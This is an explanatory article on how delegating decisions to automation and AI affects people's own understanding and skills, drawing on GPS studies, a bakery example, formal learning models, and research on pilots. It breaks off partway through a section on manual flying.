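# How delegating decisions to AI affects people's own understanding of the world

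## What is an internal model, and what changes when a decision is delegated?

Delegating a decision to an automatic system means letting the system make it or carry it out. Pilots have done this with autopilots for decades, and plant operators with automatic controllers. Drivers do it with satellite navigation and, more recently, doctors, programmers and office workers have started doing it with artificial intelligence (AI). A person who only asks for a recommendation and makes the final decision is better described as taking advice. Either way, the decision may improve. Whether the person keeps learning about the subject of the decision is a separate question, which researchers in psychology, medicine and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied in different ways.

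A driver moves to a new town, follows spoken route guidance everywhere for a year, and is rarely late. One evening her phone dies halfway home and she has to find the rest of the way herself. Whether she manages depends on what she believes about the town's layout, which can't be judged from how often she arrived on time.

### Internal models

An internal model is what a person believes about how some part of the world works, which they use to predict what will happen and what their actions will do. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) recounts that Craik's models run faster than real time, so a person can anticipate events and choose an action before the events happen. Craik's example was Kelvin's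 tide predictor, a machine with geared shafts and a crank that forecast the tides even though no part of it resembled the moon or the sea.

The later psychological theory, which Johnson-Laird did much to develop, is more demanding. It holds that a mental model shares the structure of the situation it represents, as far as possible, and that people reason by envisaging such models. Craik thought that people reason with verbal rules instead. This disagreement doesn't matter for delegation, because in both theories people use a model to work out the effect of an action that nobody has taken yet.

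*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) distinguishes two ways of learning to navigate. A person can learn where landmarks lie in relation to one another, forming a mental map, or can learn a sequence of movements, such as turning left at the church. Either will get a driver home, but if roadworks close the street by the church, only the mental map helps the driver find a detour. Dahmani and Bohbot point out that following turn-by-turn instructions resembles learning the sequence of movements.

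### The model of the task and the model of the tool

The driver has also spent the year learning about the guidance. She knows that its estimated arrival times are too early in the rain and that it loses the signal in the tunnel. These beliefs about when the system is right or wrong make up her model of the tool, while her beliefs about the town make up her model of the task. The psychological term *mental model* covers both kinds. In the usage that *Understanding Is a Process* traces to Gentner and Stevens, it means what users come to believe about a situation or another agent, partly from dealing with it and partly from their own inferences.

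One of these models can improve while the other doesn't. After a year, the driver may be an excellent judge of her navigation app and still not know which side of the river she lives on. A taxi driver who has worked in the same town for thirty years and is using the app for the first time knows the town well but not the app. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, make nearly the same distinction for surgeons. They separate "AI fluency", knowing how to use AI well, from "AI independence", being able to practise safely when it is unavailable or wrong, and they rank independence higher. The paper is an editorial, so the ranking is an opinion, but the distinction is sound.

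The two models are not fully independent, though. Someone who does not know the town will notice when the app leads her into a dead end, but not when it picks a route ten minutes longer than necessary, because she never drives the shorter one. Her picture of the tool then rests on the failures she can see without local knowledge. Similarly, Vaishya and Vaish point out that an experienced surgeon can compare a recommendation with years of cases, while a trainee may use the recommendation itself as the framework.

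### Which steps of a decision the person gives up

A decision can be broken into gathering information, interpreting it, choosing, acting and seeing the result. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is still the usual account of how machines take over such steps. Under this model, a designer can automate four functions, each to a different degree: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

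They used a ten-level scale for selecting decisions and actions. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. At level 7 it always reports to the person afterwards, at level 8 it reports if asked, at level 9 it reports whatever it selects, and at level 10 it reports nothing.

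Their four functions end with the action. The table adds a fifth step, seeing the result, which is when a person can compare what happened with what they expected. Psychologists call the gap between the two a prediction error. The table compares the five steps across the three arrangements that matter most for AI.

| Step | Taking advice (about level 4) | Approving a proposed action (level 5) | Full delegation (level 7 and above) |
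|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Open to the person, though the system has usually done it already | System, with spot checks by the person | System |
| Interpreting it | Open to the person, often with the system's answer in view | System | System |
| Choosing | Person, starting from the system's suggestion | System proposes, person accepts or refuses | System |
| Acting | Person | System | System |
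| Seeing the result | Person | Person, if they follow it up | Person, only if a report reaches them |

The level of automation does not determine how much thinking the person does. Many entries in the column for advice are "open to the person", which means the person may or may not do that part of the thinking. Vaishya and Vaish compare two routines for a trainee surgeon. In one, the trainee forms a diagnosis and a plan, then compares them with the AI's recommendation. In the other, the trainee sees the recommendation first and checks it. Final authority and the level on the automation scale are the same in both routines, but only the trainee who goes first practises generating an answer. The other may become very good at verifying answers without learning to produce one.

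Which step the machine takes over also matters. In the simulations reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people performed best when the system carried out the task for them, but they found it harder to recover when the system failed because they had not been doing that step themselves.

Software development illustrates how quickly work can move across the columns of the table. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and counts lines of production code that the company's records attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because those records have gaps. An AI developer is also not a typical employer.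 Its engineers now mostly direct and review, which is close to approving proposed actions. An automated reviewer also reads each proposed change before it merges, so some of the checking has moved too. One employee describes a problem like the driver's, with days when everything breaks "and I don't understand why", though a single remark doesn't show how common this is.

### Over-reliance, complacency, automation bias and deskilling

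Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when one's own judgement, or the available evidence, would have been better. Suppose the driver would pick the best route 60% of the time by herself and the app picks it 90% of the time. If she always follows the app, she will sometimes take a worse route, but she is still right to follow it each time unless she has some sign that the particular route is bad. Counting how often people accept wrong advice therefore does not by itself measure over-reliance.

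Automation complacency is checking a system too little because it usually works. For example, the driver stops glancing at road signs after a few months without an error. Automation bias is giving automated advice too much weight. It leads to two kinds of error, which Vaishya and Vaish trace to a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Riley. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when the driver follows the app's directions into a one-way street despite a sign forbidding the turn. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when she drives a tall van at a low bridge that the app did not flag. Complacency and bias overlap in practice, since someone who has stopped checking tends to make both errors.

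All of these can occur in a person whose own abilities are intact, whereas deskilling is the loss of an ability a person once had. Bainbridge (1983), writing about operators who supervise automatic industrial processes, warned that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Her description closely fits the idea of an internal model. A skilled operator acts on a prediction of what the plant will do, while one who is out of practice has to act, wait and look, and then has trouble telling whether an odd reading means a fault in the plant or a misjudged adjustment of his own. He is also likely to be taking over when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

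Bainbridge also saw that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills that their successors would have no chance to acquire. Writers now use the term "never-skilling" for cases where people never develop a skill in the first place. The driver who has used the app since arriving in town is an example, at least when it comes to knowing that town. The distinction between deskilling and never-skilling matters for research because a before-and-after comparison can detect deskilling but will show no loss in someone who had no skill at the start.

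### Knowledge, skill, persistence and capacity

The driver may fail to get home for several different reasons, and studies of AI and learning often measure one but report it as another.

A driver who struggles without her navigation app may lack knowledge, such as where the bridges are. She may lack practised skill in keeping her bearings and reading an unfamiliar street plan, which would trouble her in any town. Or she may have enough of both but be less willing to persist, giving up after two wrong turns because she is no longer used to being lost. Finally, her general mental capacity may have changed, including her working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information over a few seconds. This would show in tasks that have nothing to do with driving, and it is by far the largest claim of the four. A gap in knowledge may close after a few weeks of driving without the app, but there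 is no reason to expect the same of a loss of general capacity.

In research on satellite navigation, the evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. Studies fairly often find that people learn less about a particular route when they follow GPS, and Dahmani and Bohbot cite several of them. Their own study looked at spatial memory more broadly. They tested 50 regular drivers in unfamiliar virtual mazes, where knowing Montreal, the city they drove in, could not help. Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use had worse spatial memory in the mazes. Among the 13 drivers they retested about three years later, heavier GPS use since the first test was associated with a steeper decline in spatial memory.

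Thirteen people is a very small sample, and nobody assigned them to use GPS. *How is GPS used?* also reports that people who depend more on GPS navigate worse, and discusses the possibility that they do not exercise their own ability. But poor navigators also have more reason to use GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot answer that their heavier users had not taken to GPS because they felt they had a bad sense of direction. This helps their case somewhat, though it relies on self-report. Among healthy older drivers, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that greater dependence went with a poorer self-rated sense of direction but not with worse measured navigation, perhaps because these drivers had formed their skills before the devices became common. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS Use and Navigation Ability*, pooled 18 studies and found that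 greater GPS use went with poorer mental representations of one's surroundings, but they judged 69% of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

So the claim about knowledge of a route is reasonably well supported, while the claim about lasting navigational skill is plausible but much less certain. Worse scores in a maze would not by themselves show that general ability had declined.

### Why the test has to take the tool away

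A person's results while using a tool are the results of the pair. Some simple arithmetic shows how little they reveal about the person. Let *a* be the share of cases the tool gets right, *h* the share the person would get right alone, and *r* the share in which the person follows the tool. If the person does not pick those cases with any special insight, the joint score is

*S* = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *h*

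When the person always follows the tool, *r* is 1 and *h*, the person's own accuracy, drops out of the formula. An expert and someone who has learned nothing then get the same score. Even at *r* = 0.9, with a tool that is right 95% of the time, the joint score falls only from 93.5% to 90.5% when the person's own accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. A person who is good at judging when to overrule the tool will do better than the formula predicts, but we still can't tell from the score whether they understand the task or have learned when the tool tends to be wrong.

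An unassisted test measures *h* directly, because it records what the person can do once the tool is gone. Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant (2019) ran one on the streets of Zurich in *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?* They had 64 people walk an unfamiliar route of about 800 metres with a map on a tablet. For some walkers the map always showed their position, while others had to press a button to see it for ten seconds. The tablet drew some walkers' attention to landmarks, and the rest had to pick and describe three of their own. On the way out, the groups did not differ significantly in time, and nobody took a wrong turn. The experimenter then asked them to walk the same route back without the tablet. The groups differed only on this return walk, where people whose system had done more for them seemed not to have learned enough to get back without errors.

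All the walkers were given their route, but they differed in how much they had to work out where they were and decide what to look at. This suggests that delegating the early steps of a decision, and not only the choice itself, can reduce a person's understanding. However, walkers who described their own landmarks had an extra task as well as less automation, and that task may explain some of what they learned.

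An unassisted test needs a comparison too, because a low score could mean that the person lost an ability, never had it, or was disrupted by the sudden change in working conditions. Random assignment, as in Zurich, accounts for differences that existed beforehand, and a second test later helps distinguish a brief disruption from a lasting gap.

If the tool will always be available, only the joint score matters for many purposes. Few people mind being slow at long division, for example. The unassisted score matters more when the tool sometimes fails or when someone has the job of catching its mistakes. A reviewer who has to overrule a wrong recommendation needs grounds that did not come from the recommendation, and the unassisted test is the more direct way to find out whether the reviewer has any.

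## Why might delegating a decision stop a person learning from it?

The Zurich walkers whose tablets did more for them had more trouble finding their way back, but that result doesn't explain why. Delegating a decision could stop someone learning from it in at least five ways, and several can be at work at once. An imaginary small bakery can illustrate all of them. The baker used to decide each evening how many loaves of each kind to make the next day, and now she lets forecasting software decide. Her case can show what might happen, but it is not evidence that it does.

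### Five ways the learning can stop

When the baker set the numbers herself, she had to guess how much she would sell. If she made forty rye loaves, she expected to sell about forty, and fifteen left over at closing time meant she had been wrong by fifteen. Now that the software sets them, she may have no expectation, in which case fifteen unsold loaves can't surprise her. In error-driven theories of learning, people revise a belief in proportion to the prediction error, so someone who made no prediction has no error to learn from. The baker could easily fix this by writing down her own number before looking at the software's.

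She also gets less practice. Estimating demand means reading the weather forecast, remembering the school holidays and knowing which café doubles its order in June. If she stops doing this, she will gradually forget how, much like Bainbridge's plant operators. She would then lose knowledge she already had, while not making a prediction only stops her from adding to it. An apprentice who joined after the software arrived would be a case of never-skilling, because he would not have learned to estimate demand in the first place.

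The baker also no longer experiments with things like a walnut loaf or a second batch at noon, and she can't learn how a product sells if nobody bakes it. People can stop experimenting too early even without software. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) contains a theorem about a decision-maker who follows the Gittins index, a strategy that scores each option by its likely reward and by how much there is to learn from trying it. If the true probability of a bad outcome is below some critical level, the decision-maker either experiments forever and ends up with an accurate estimate, or stops at some point with an estimate at or above that level, which is too high. The error goes in only one direction because he stops only when the bad outcome looks likely, and he then makes no more trials that could correct him. A baker who drops the walnut loaf after two bad Fridays may believe for the rest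 of her career that nobody likes walnut. The theorem isn't about delegation, and software might either end her experiments or try more products than she would have.

The baker also sees only the results of what the software chose. If it orders forty rye loaves and they sell out by two o'clock, she doesn't learn whether sixty would have sold. Anyone who makes a choice has this problem, but the software may also choose for reasons she can't see. Suppose it schedules walnut bread only on days when it forecasts unusually high demand. The bread will then nearly always sell out, and she may wrongly conclude that it would sell out every day.

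Finally, she may put the result down to the software, deciding that it was right if the rye sells out and wrong if it doesn't. She learns a little about the software each time, but her beliefs about who buys rye bread on a Friday stay the same, even if she had expected a different result.

### A rule for revising a belief

A simple rule makes the last possibility precise:

*V* ← *V* + *αw*(*o* − *V*)

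*V* is the baker's estimate of the chance that the rye will sell out on a Friday. The outcome *o* is 1 if it sells out and 0 if it doesn't, so *o* − *V* is her prediction error. The learning rate *α* is the fraction of the error by which she would normally change her estimate. Without *w*, this is the standard error-driven rule, which goes back to Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 theory of conditioning. The factor *w* is the share of each Friday's outcome that she treats as evidence about her customers, from 0, where she learns nothing about them, to 1, where she counts the outcome in full.

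Suppose she starts with *V* = 0.5, the true chance is 0.8, and *α* = 0.3. If the rye sells out on the first Friday, her belief rises to 0.65 with *w* = 1, but only to 0.53 with *w* = 0.2. Individual Fridays vary, but if *c* is the true chance and *V*₀ her starting belief, the expected belief after *n* Fridays is

*c* + (*V*₀ − *c*)(1 − *αw*)ⁿ

After ten Fridays, a supermarket opens next door and the true chance falls to 0.2.

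| | Expected belief with *w* = 1 | Expected belief with *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After ten Fridays with a true chance of 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| After ten more with a true chance of 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Ten weeks after the supermarket opened, the baker who gives the software most of the credit still thinks the rye sells out almost half the time. This example illustrates the hypothesis but isn't evidence for it, because the numbers follow from the values chosen for *α* and *w* rather than from observations of real people.

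The arithmetic also shows limits to the hypothesis. As long as *w* is above zero, discounting slows learning but doesn't prevent it. If the true chance had stayed at 0.8, the expected belief would have come within 0.01 of it after ten Fridays with *w* = 1 and after 55 with *w* = 0.2. Discounting does most harm when the world changes faster than the belief can follow. In a stable world it can help, because a fast learner overreacts to each Friday. Once both beliefs have settled around 0.8, the one with *w* = 1 typically strays by about 0.17 (one standard deviation) and the one with *w* = 0.2 by about 0.07.

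The rule uses *α* and *w* only as a product, so a baker with *α* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.2 behaves exactly like one with *α* = 0.06 and *w* = 1. Experimenters can measure how fast people revise their beliefs after choices they did not make, but they can't conclude that attribution is the cause of a slow rate unless they measure or manipulate it separately.

### What crediting the tool should and should not block

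An outcome provides information about the world regardless of who or what chose the action. If forty rye loaves sell on a wet Friday, there was demand for at least forty that day, whether the baker, the software or a coin toss set the number baked.

The same sale, though, is evidence about both her customers and the software, which forecast it correctly. It is very weak evidence about her own judgement, because she didn't use it. If she credits the software, she has good reason not to think better of her own skill, but she should still take account of what the sale shows about rye bread. If *w* belongs anywhere, it belongs in the update of her beliefs about herself.

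This needs two qualifications, one of which concerns who carries out the action. If a machine also kneads the dough, the baker can learn from a good loaf that the recipe works, but not that it would work if she kneaded the dough herself. If *V* is her chance of success when she does the job herself, a low *w* is reasonable.

The other concerns how the system picks its cases. Suppose the baker thinks rye is equally likely to be popular, in which case it would sell out on 80% of ordinary Fridays, or unpopular, in which case it would sell out on 40%. If she bakes rye on a randomly chosen Friday and it sells out, her belief that it is popular should rise from 50% to 67% by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence). Now suppose the software schedules rye only on promising Fridays, when it sells out 95% of the time if it is popular and 85% of the time if it isn't.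 A sell-out should now raise her belief only to 53%, since it was likely either way. But if the rye fails to sell out, her belief should drop to 25%, the same as on a random Friday. In this example she should discount the software's successes heavily but not its failures. Someone who attributes every result to the software discounts the failures too.

It can still be sensible for her not to compare the forecast with the sales. Doing so for five minutes on each of 300 working days takes 25 hours a year, and she gains very little from it if the software is reliable and will always be there. The comparison is worthwhile if the chance that she will have to decide without the software or overrule it, multiplied by what good judgement would then save her, exceeds the value of her time. *Rationally Biased Learning* supports the general point, because the Gittins index is the best strategy in the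 standard version of this problem, where later rewards count for less than present ones, and yet it can leave a person with a wrong belief permanently. A gap in someone's knowledge therefore doesn't prove that allowing it was a mistake.

However, the calculation depends on how often the software is wrong. The baker has to learn that from outcomes, and she may not see the ones that would show its errors.

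### Finding out whether the machine is better

The management scholars de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, built a mathematical model of this difficulty, using biopsies as the example. For each patient, a doctor and a machine each make a positive or negative judgment. The doctor weighs the two judgments according to how strongly she believes the machine is the better judge, and orders a biopsy if the chance of disease looks high enough.

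A doctor who orders a biopsy learns whether the patient was ill, so she can check whether the machine was right and revise her belief about it. If she doesn't order one, she never finds out, and her belief about the machine doesn't change. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

An example with invented figures, using their formulas, shows what goes wrong. Suppose a good machine is right for 90% of patients, whether ill or healthy, a bad machine for 70%, and the doctor for 80%. One patient in ten is ill. The doctor has a good machine and follows it for 1,000 patients. It flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half of her biopsies find nothing. Each confirmed illness multiplies the odds that her machine is good by 9/7, because a good machine catches 90% of illnesses and a bad one 70%. Each false alarm divides those odds by three, because a good machine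 flags 10% of healthy patients and a bad one 30%. She sees 90 of each, so her confidence in the machine collapses even though it is good.

She has overlooked the patients the machine did not flag. A bad machine would have flagged 340 people, and this one flagged only 180. That is strong evidence in its favour, but she doesn't count it because she never checked the patients it left unflagged.

As her confidence in the machine falls, she goes back to her own judgement. She now biopsies patients who look suspicious to her, including some whom the machine cleared, and most of those turn out to be healthy. This restores her confidence in the machine, and she follows it until its false alarms make her doubt it again. In the model this cycle repeats forever, so she never permanently rejects the machine or stops overruling it. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* offers this as a new explanation of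 why people and machines can go on sharing decisions.

With these figures, the endless doubt occurs when fewer than about a third of patients are ill. If illness is more common than that, a doctor with a good machine eventually recognises that it is good. When more than about 65% of patients are ill, most of a bad machine's alarms are correct simply because most patients are ill. Chance then determines whether the doctor becomes permanently convinced that the machine is better than she is.

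De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the doctor in their model always ends up with the right belief about the machine if she takes proper account of both verdicts in every case, including those without a biopsy. She doesn't have to give the cases without a biopsy full weight. In the example where one patient in ten is ill, anything above about 0.43 of their proper weight is enough.

Doctors may overrule a good machine partly because they aren't learning how to use it well, and not only because they mistrust it. De Véricourt makes this point in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release from the business school where he and Gurkan teach. The doctor in their basic model has no prejudice against machines. When they add prejudice by having her give extra weight to the machine's mistakes, she can end up permanently dismissing a good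 machine. Enough prejudice also protects her from trusting a bad one.

The model contains no data from real doctors, and it assumes the doctor knows more than a real one would. She already knows how common the disease is, how accurate she is herself, and how accurate a good and a bad machine would be. She only has to find out which machine she has. Because she has nothing to learn about the task itself, the model shows only how learning about the tool can fail.

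In *2-Step Agent* (2026), the person also learns about the world from the AI's predictions, a possibility that the five mechanisms leave out. A good forecast is evidence about how customers behave, so the baker might learn more with the software than without it. But a forecast describes what happens under past practice. Suppose she has halved the price of rye at noon for years, and the software correctly predicts from those sales that the rye will sell out on 90% of Fridays. If she believes that the discount makes no difference, she will take the forecast to mean that the rye would sell out at full price, drop the discount and end the day with unsold loaves. *2-Step Agent* makes the general point that a well-calibrated prediction, combined with a mistaken prior belief, can be enough to make outcomes worse, even when the person updates by Bayes' rule.

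### The feedback loop between skill and delegation

De Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor never gets better or worse at diagnosis, however much of it she does. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model what happens when skill does change in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. A person faces many similar tasks and delegates a share *d* of them to an AI. An outside evaluator, such as a teacher, scores all the results. The person's skill *s* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance without help. The AI has a fixed skill *a* on the same scale.

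Skill changes according to

rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ds*]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning from practice, which is larger when the person does more of the tasks herself and when she has more left to learn. The second term represents forgetting, which is larger when she delegates more of the tasks and when she has more skill to lose. Δ sets the strength of forgetting. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) keeps skill between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose it for mathematical reasons and don't claim that people learn exactly this way.

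Delegation changes according to

rate of change of *d* = *κd*(1 − *d*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

The squares measure how far the person's work and the AI's work fall short of perfect. She delegates more when the AI's work is better and less when her own is. The constant *κ* sets how quickly she adjusts.

If she never adjusts the share of tasks she delegates, *d*, her skill settles at (1 − *d*)/(1 − *d* + Δ*d*), whatever level it started at. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates half of her tasks ends up with a skill of one third.

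When a person adjusts how much she delegates in response to results, she can end up either with full skill and delegating nothing, or delegating everything with no skill left. Which one she reaches depends on where she starts, and two people who start close together but on opposite sides of the boundary between these outcomes end up far apart. Huang and Vishnoi call this path dependence.

Suppose an AI and two people all have a skill of 0.5, again with Δ = 2. One person delegates 30% of her tasks and the other delegates 36% of his. At that skill, the boundary between improving and declining is delegating one third of tasks. For the person at 30%, practice slightly outweighs forgetting, so her skill rises above the AI's. Her own work now scores better, so she delegates less, practises more and keeps improving. For the person at 36%, forgetting slightly outweighs practice, so his skill falls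 below the AI's. The AI's work then looks better to him, and he delegates more and practises less. Neither makes an obvious mistake, since both move towards whatever is currently working better.

Beginners are more vulnerable because the boundary is lower for people with less skill. A better AI lowers it for everyone. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundary for a person at 0.5 falls from a third to at most a ninth, so if she was safely delegating 30% of her decisions, she is now on her way to losing her skill. In a variant where the AI keeps improving, the boundary can fall below the share a person delegates, even if she started on the safe side.

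Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI may do better with it at first, but always ends up doing worse than if she had never used it. In their simulations, this reversal can come much later when the AI is better. An evaluation that ends before the reversal would record only the benefit.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any AI that isn't. This is a reasonable simplification for tasks that people can perfect through practice. But no amount of practice will let a person overtake a chess program, and where human skill levels off below the AI's, a person may get better results with the AI indefinitely. She would still lose the skill, but her results would not suffer as long as the AI was available.

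The two end states are less sensitive to the model's details. Huang and Vishnoi tried other ways of measuring performance, two separate skills instead of one, random noise in how people judge the AI, and an AI whose results depend partly on the user's skill. Two end states appeared each time, though the evidence for several variants comes from simulations, not proofs. People who overestimate the AI are more likely to end up without skill. This links the model to de Véricourt and Gurkan's, in which a person can become convinced that a bad machine is good.

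In the basic version of Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person learns nothing from a delegated task, which amounts to setting *w* to zero for delegated work and adding forgetting. The model therefore assumes the effect that the attribution hypothesis would have to explain, so it can't count as evidence for the hypothesis. In one variant, the person can learn by studying the AI's work. The low-skill end state remains, but it is less severe. If she learns from the AI's work as strongly as she forgets, she ends up with half of the AI's skill instead of none.

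The model also omits much of how people use AI at work. Each task is either wholly delegated or wholly the person's own, so nobody checks, corrects or argues with the AI's output. The evaluator scores every task, whereas the biopsy doctor found out about only some of her cases. The person also considers only current performance. Huang and Vishnoi show that if she adds a penalty for delegating because she wants to preserve her skill, the effect is the same as if the AI were less capable, and more starting points lead to full skill.

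Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a description of general patterns and have not fitted it to human data, so it can't be used to estimate whether the slide takes weeks or decades, or whether real people are near a boundary. They propose testing it by recording the share of tasks people delegate and occasionally giving them one to do alone. If the model is right, people who start on opposite sides of the estimated boundary should diverge in both skill and reliance. So far they have run the procedure only on synthetic data.

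## What did automation do to pilots?

Airline pilots offer some evidence of how years of delegation affect people, because researchers have tested what pilots can still do without automation. In a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and the flight management computer stores the route and guides the aircraft from one waypoint to the next. The flight director displays steering commands for a pilot who is flying by hand. Pilots can switch off some of these systems and leave others on, so researchers can test which skills have declined.

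### The ironies of automation

Much of this research starts from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder.

Her argument begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails.

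To take over from an automated system, the operator has to know how the process behaves. Bainbridge gives two reasons to expect this knowledge to be poor. First, people recall things more easily if they use them often. Her example is a school subject that someone once passed an exam in and has ignored ever since. Second, she holds that this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback about whether it worked, so operators who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises won't understand much of it or remember it for long.

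The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. They used the readings to work out predictions and decisions, which they then kept in their heads. Someone who has been sitting beside an automatic controller and has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this.

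Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging which of its decisions to reject.

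She therefore concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

Scattered studies support Bainbridge's argument, but one of them complicates it. Johannsen and Rouse found in 1981 that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, such as bad weather, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. They suggested that the autopilot freed pilots to think about other things during an emergency. The effect of automation on people's understanding may therefore depend on how they use the attention it frees.

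### Watching a machine that usually works

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice that an automatic system has failed. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

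After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. In a version of the experiment where watching the systems was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

The second result doesn't fit Bainbridge's explanation very well. If people can't watch a quiet instrument for long, they should have done badly when watching was their only job. However, the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about the limit she gives, and a real cockpit can go for months without a failure. The experiment does show that people stop checking a steady machine when they have other things to do. That may be sensible, since the steering and the fuel also needed attention.

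In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives recommendations in a specialised field, and then had it fail. Slower decisions after the failure went together with poorer situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it. This is an interpretation of their results, but it agrees with what happened on the return walk in Zurich.

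Researchers had long treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of decision-making. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. A pilot busy with other tasks checks the automatic system less often and misses its failures. A person using a decision aid may not look at evidence that contradicts its recommendation, or may look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias.

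This limits learning, though the experiments didn't measure that directly. Someone who never took in the evidence against a recommendation can't use it to revise a belief, however willing they are to learn.

### Flying by hand

The experiments on monitoring lasted minutes or hours. To find out what years of automation do, researchers have to test working pilots.

For his doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009; main study published with colleagues in 2010), Ebbatson tested 66 airline pilots who had just passed a two-day licence check. In a Boeing 737 simulator, each pilot flew an approach by hand in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. At the end, cloud hid the runway and the pilot had to climb away. An examiner judged 78% of the pilots to have desirable handling skills and 22% to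 have tolerable but notably weaker skills.

Recent practice predicted how well the pilots did, at least for airspeed, but total flying hours didn't. The pilots had flown an average of three manual approaches in the previous month, ranging from none to ten, and those who had flown more held their speed more steadily on the approach. Among the 46 pilots in that analysis, the correlation between recent manual approaches and variation in speed was −0.44. Pilots who had spent more of their careers in older, less automated aircraft moved the controls somewhat differently, but they didn't keep the aircraft closer to its intended path or speed.

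Ebbatson concludes that a long career of manual flying doesn't protect the skills of a pilot who has stopped practising, but his statistics are less decisive. He compared 74 measures of performance with both recent practice and career experience, so three or four for each would have reached the usual 5% threshold by chance. His reported probabilities also imply that he used a one-sided test for recent practice, which is easier to pass, and a two-sided test for career experience. With two-sided tests for both, five results are significant for recent practice and six for career experience. The airspeed result is significant with either test, and it matters because poor speed control recurs in accidents involving manual flying.

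It is also unclear whether flying by hand maintains pilots' skill or skilled pilots choose to fly by hand more, since nobody told these pilots how often to do it. Some experienced pilots told Ebbatson they were in a "catch 22" because they might stray outside the permitted limits if they switched the automation off, but their skills would decay if they left it on. A pilot who leaves the autopilot on because they feel rusty is in much the same loop as the people in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

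Ebbatson expected the effect to be larger on long-haul routes, where a pilot may fly only six or eight times a month and handle the controls on a fraction of those flights. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, who flew an approach by hand using only the basic instruments. Long-haul crews flew it less accurately, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. This is stronger evidence than the thesis because the sample is larger and random, though airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul and short-haul fleets at random.

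### Keeping track of the flight

Steering an aircraft accurately and knowing where it is are different abilities, and automation has taken over much of both. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested them separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, in a simulator for about five hours.

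In the steering test, the pilots followed a programmed route with different amounts of automation. In the most demanding condition, they had neither autopilot nor flight director. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised this way, but most of the 16 flew the route reasonably well.

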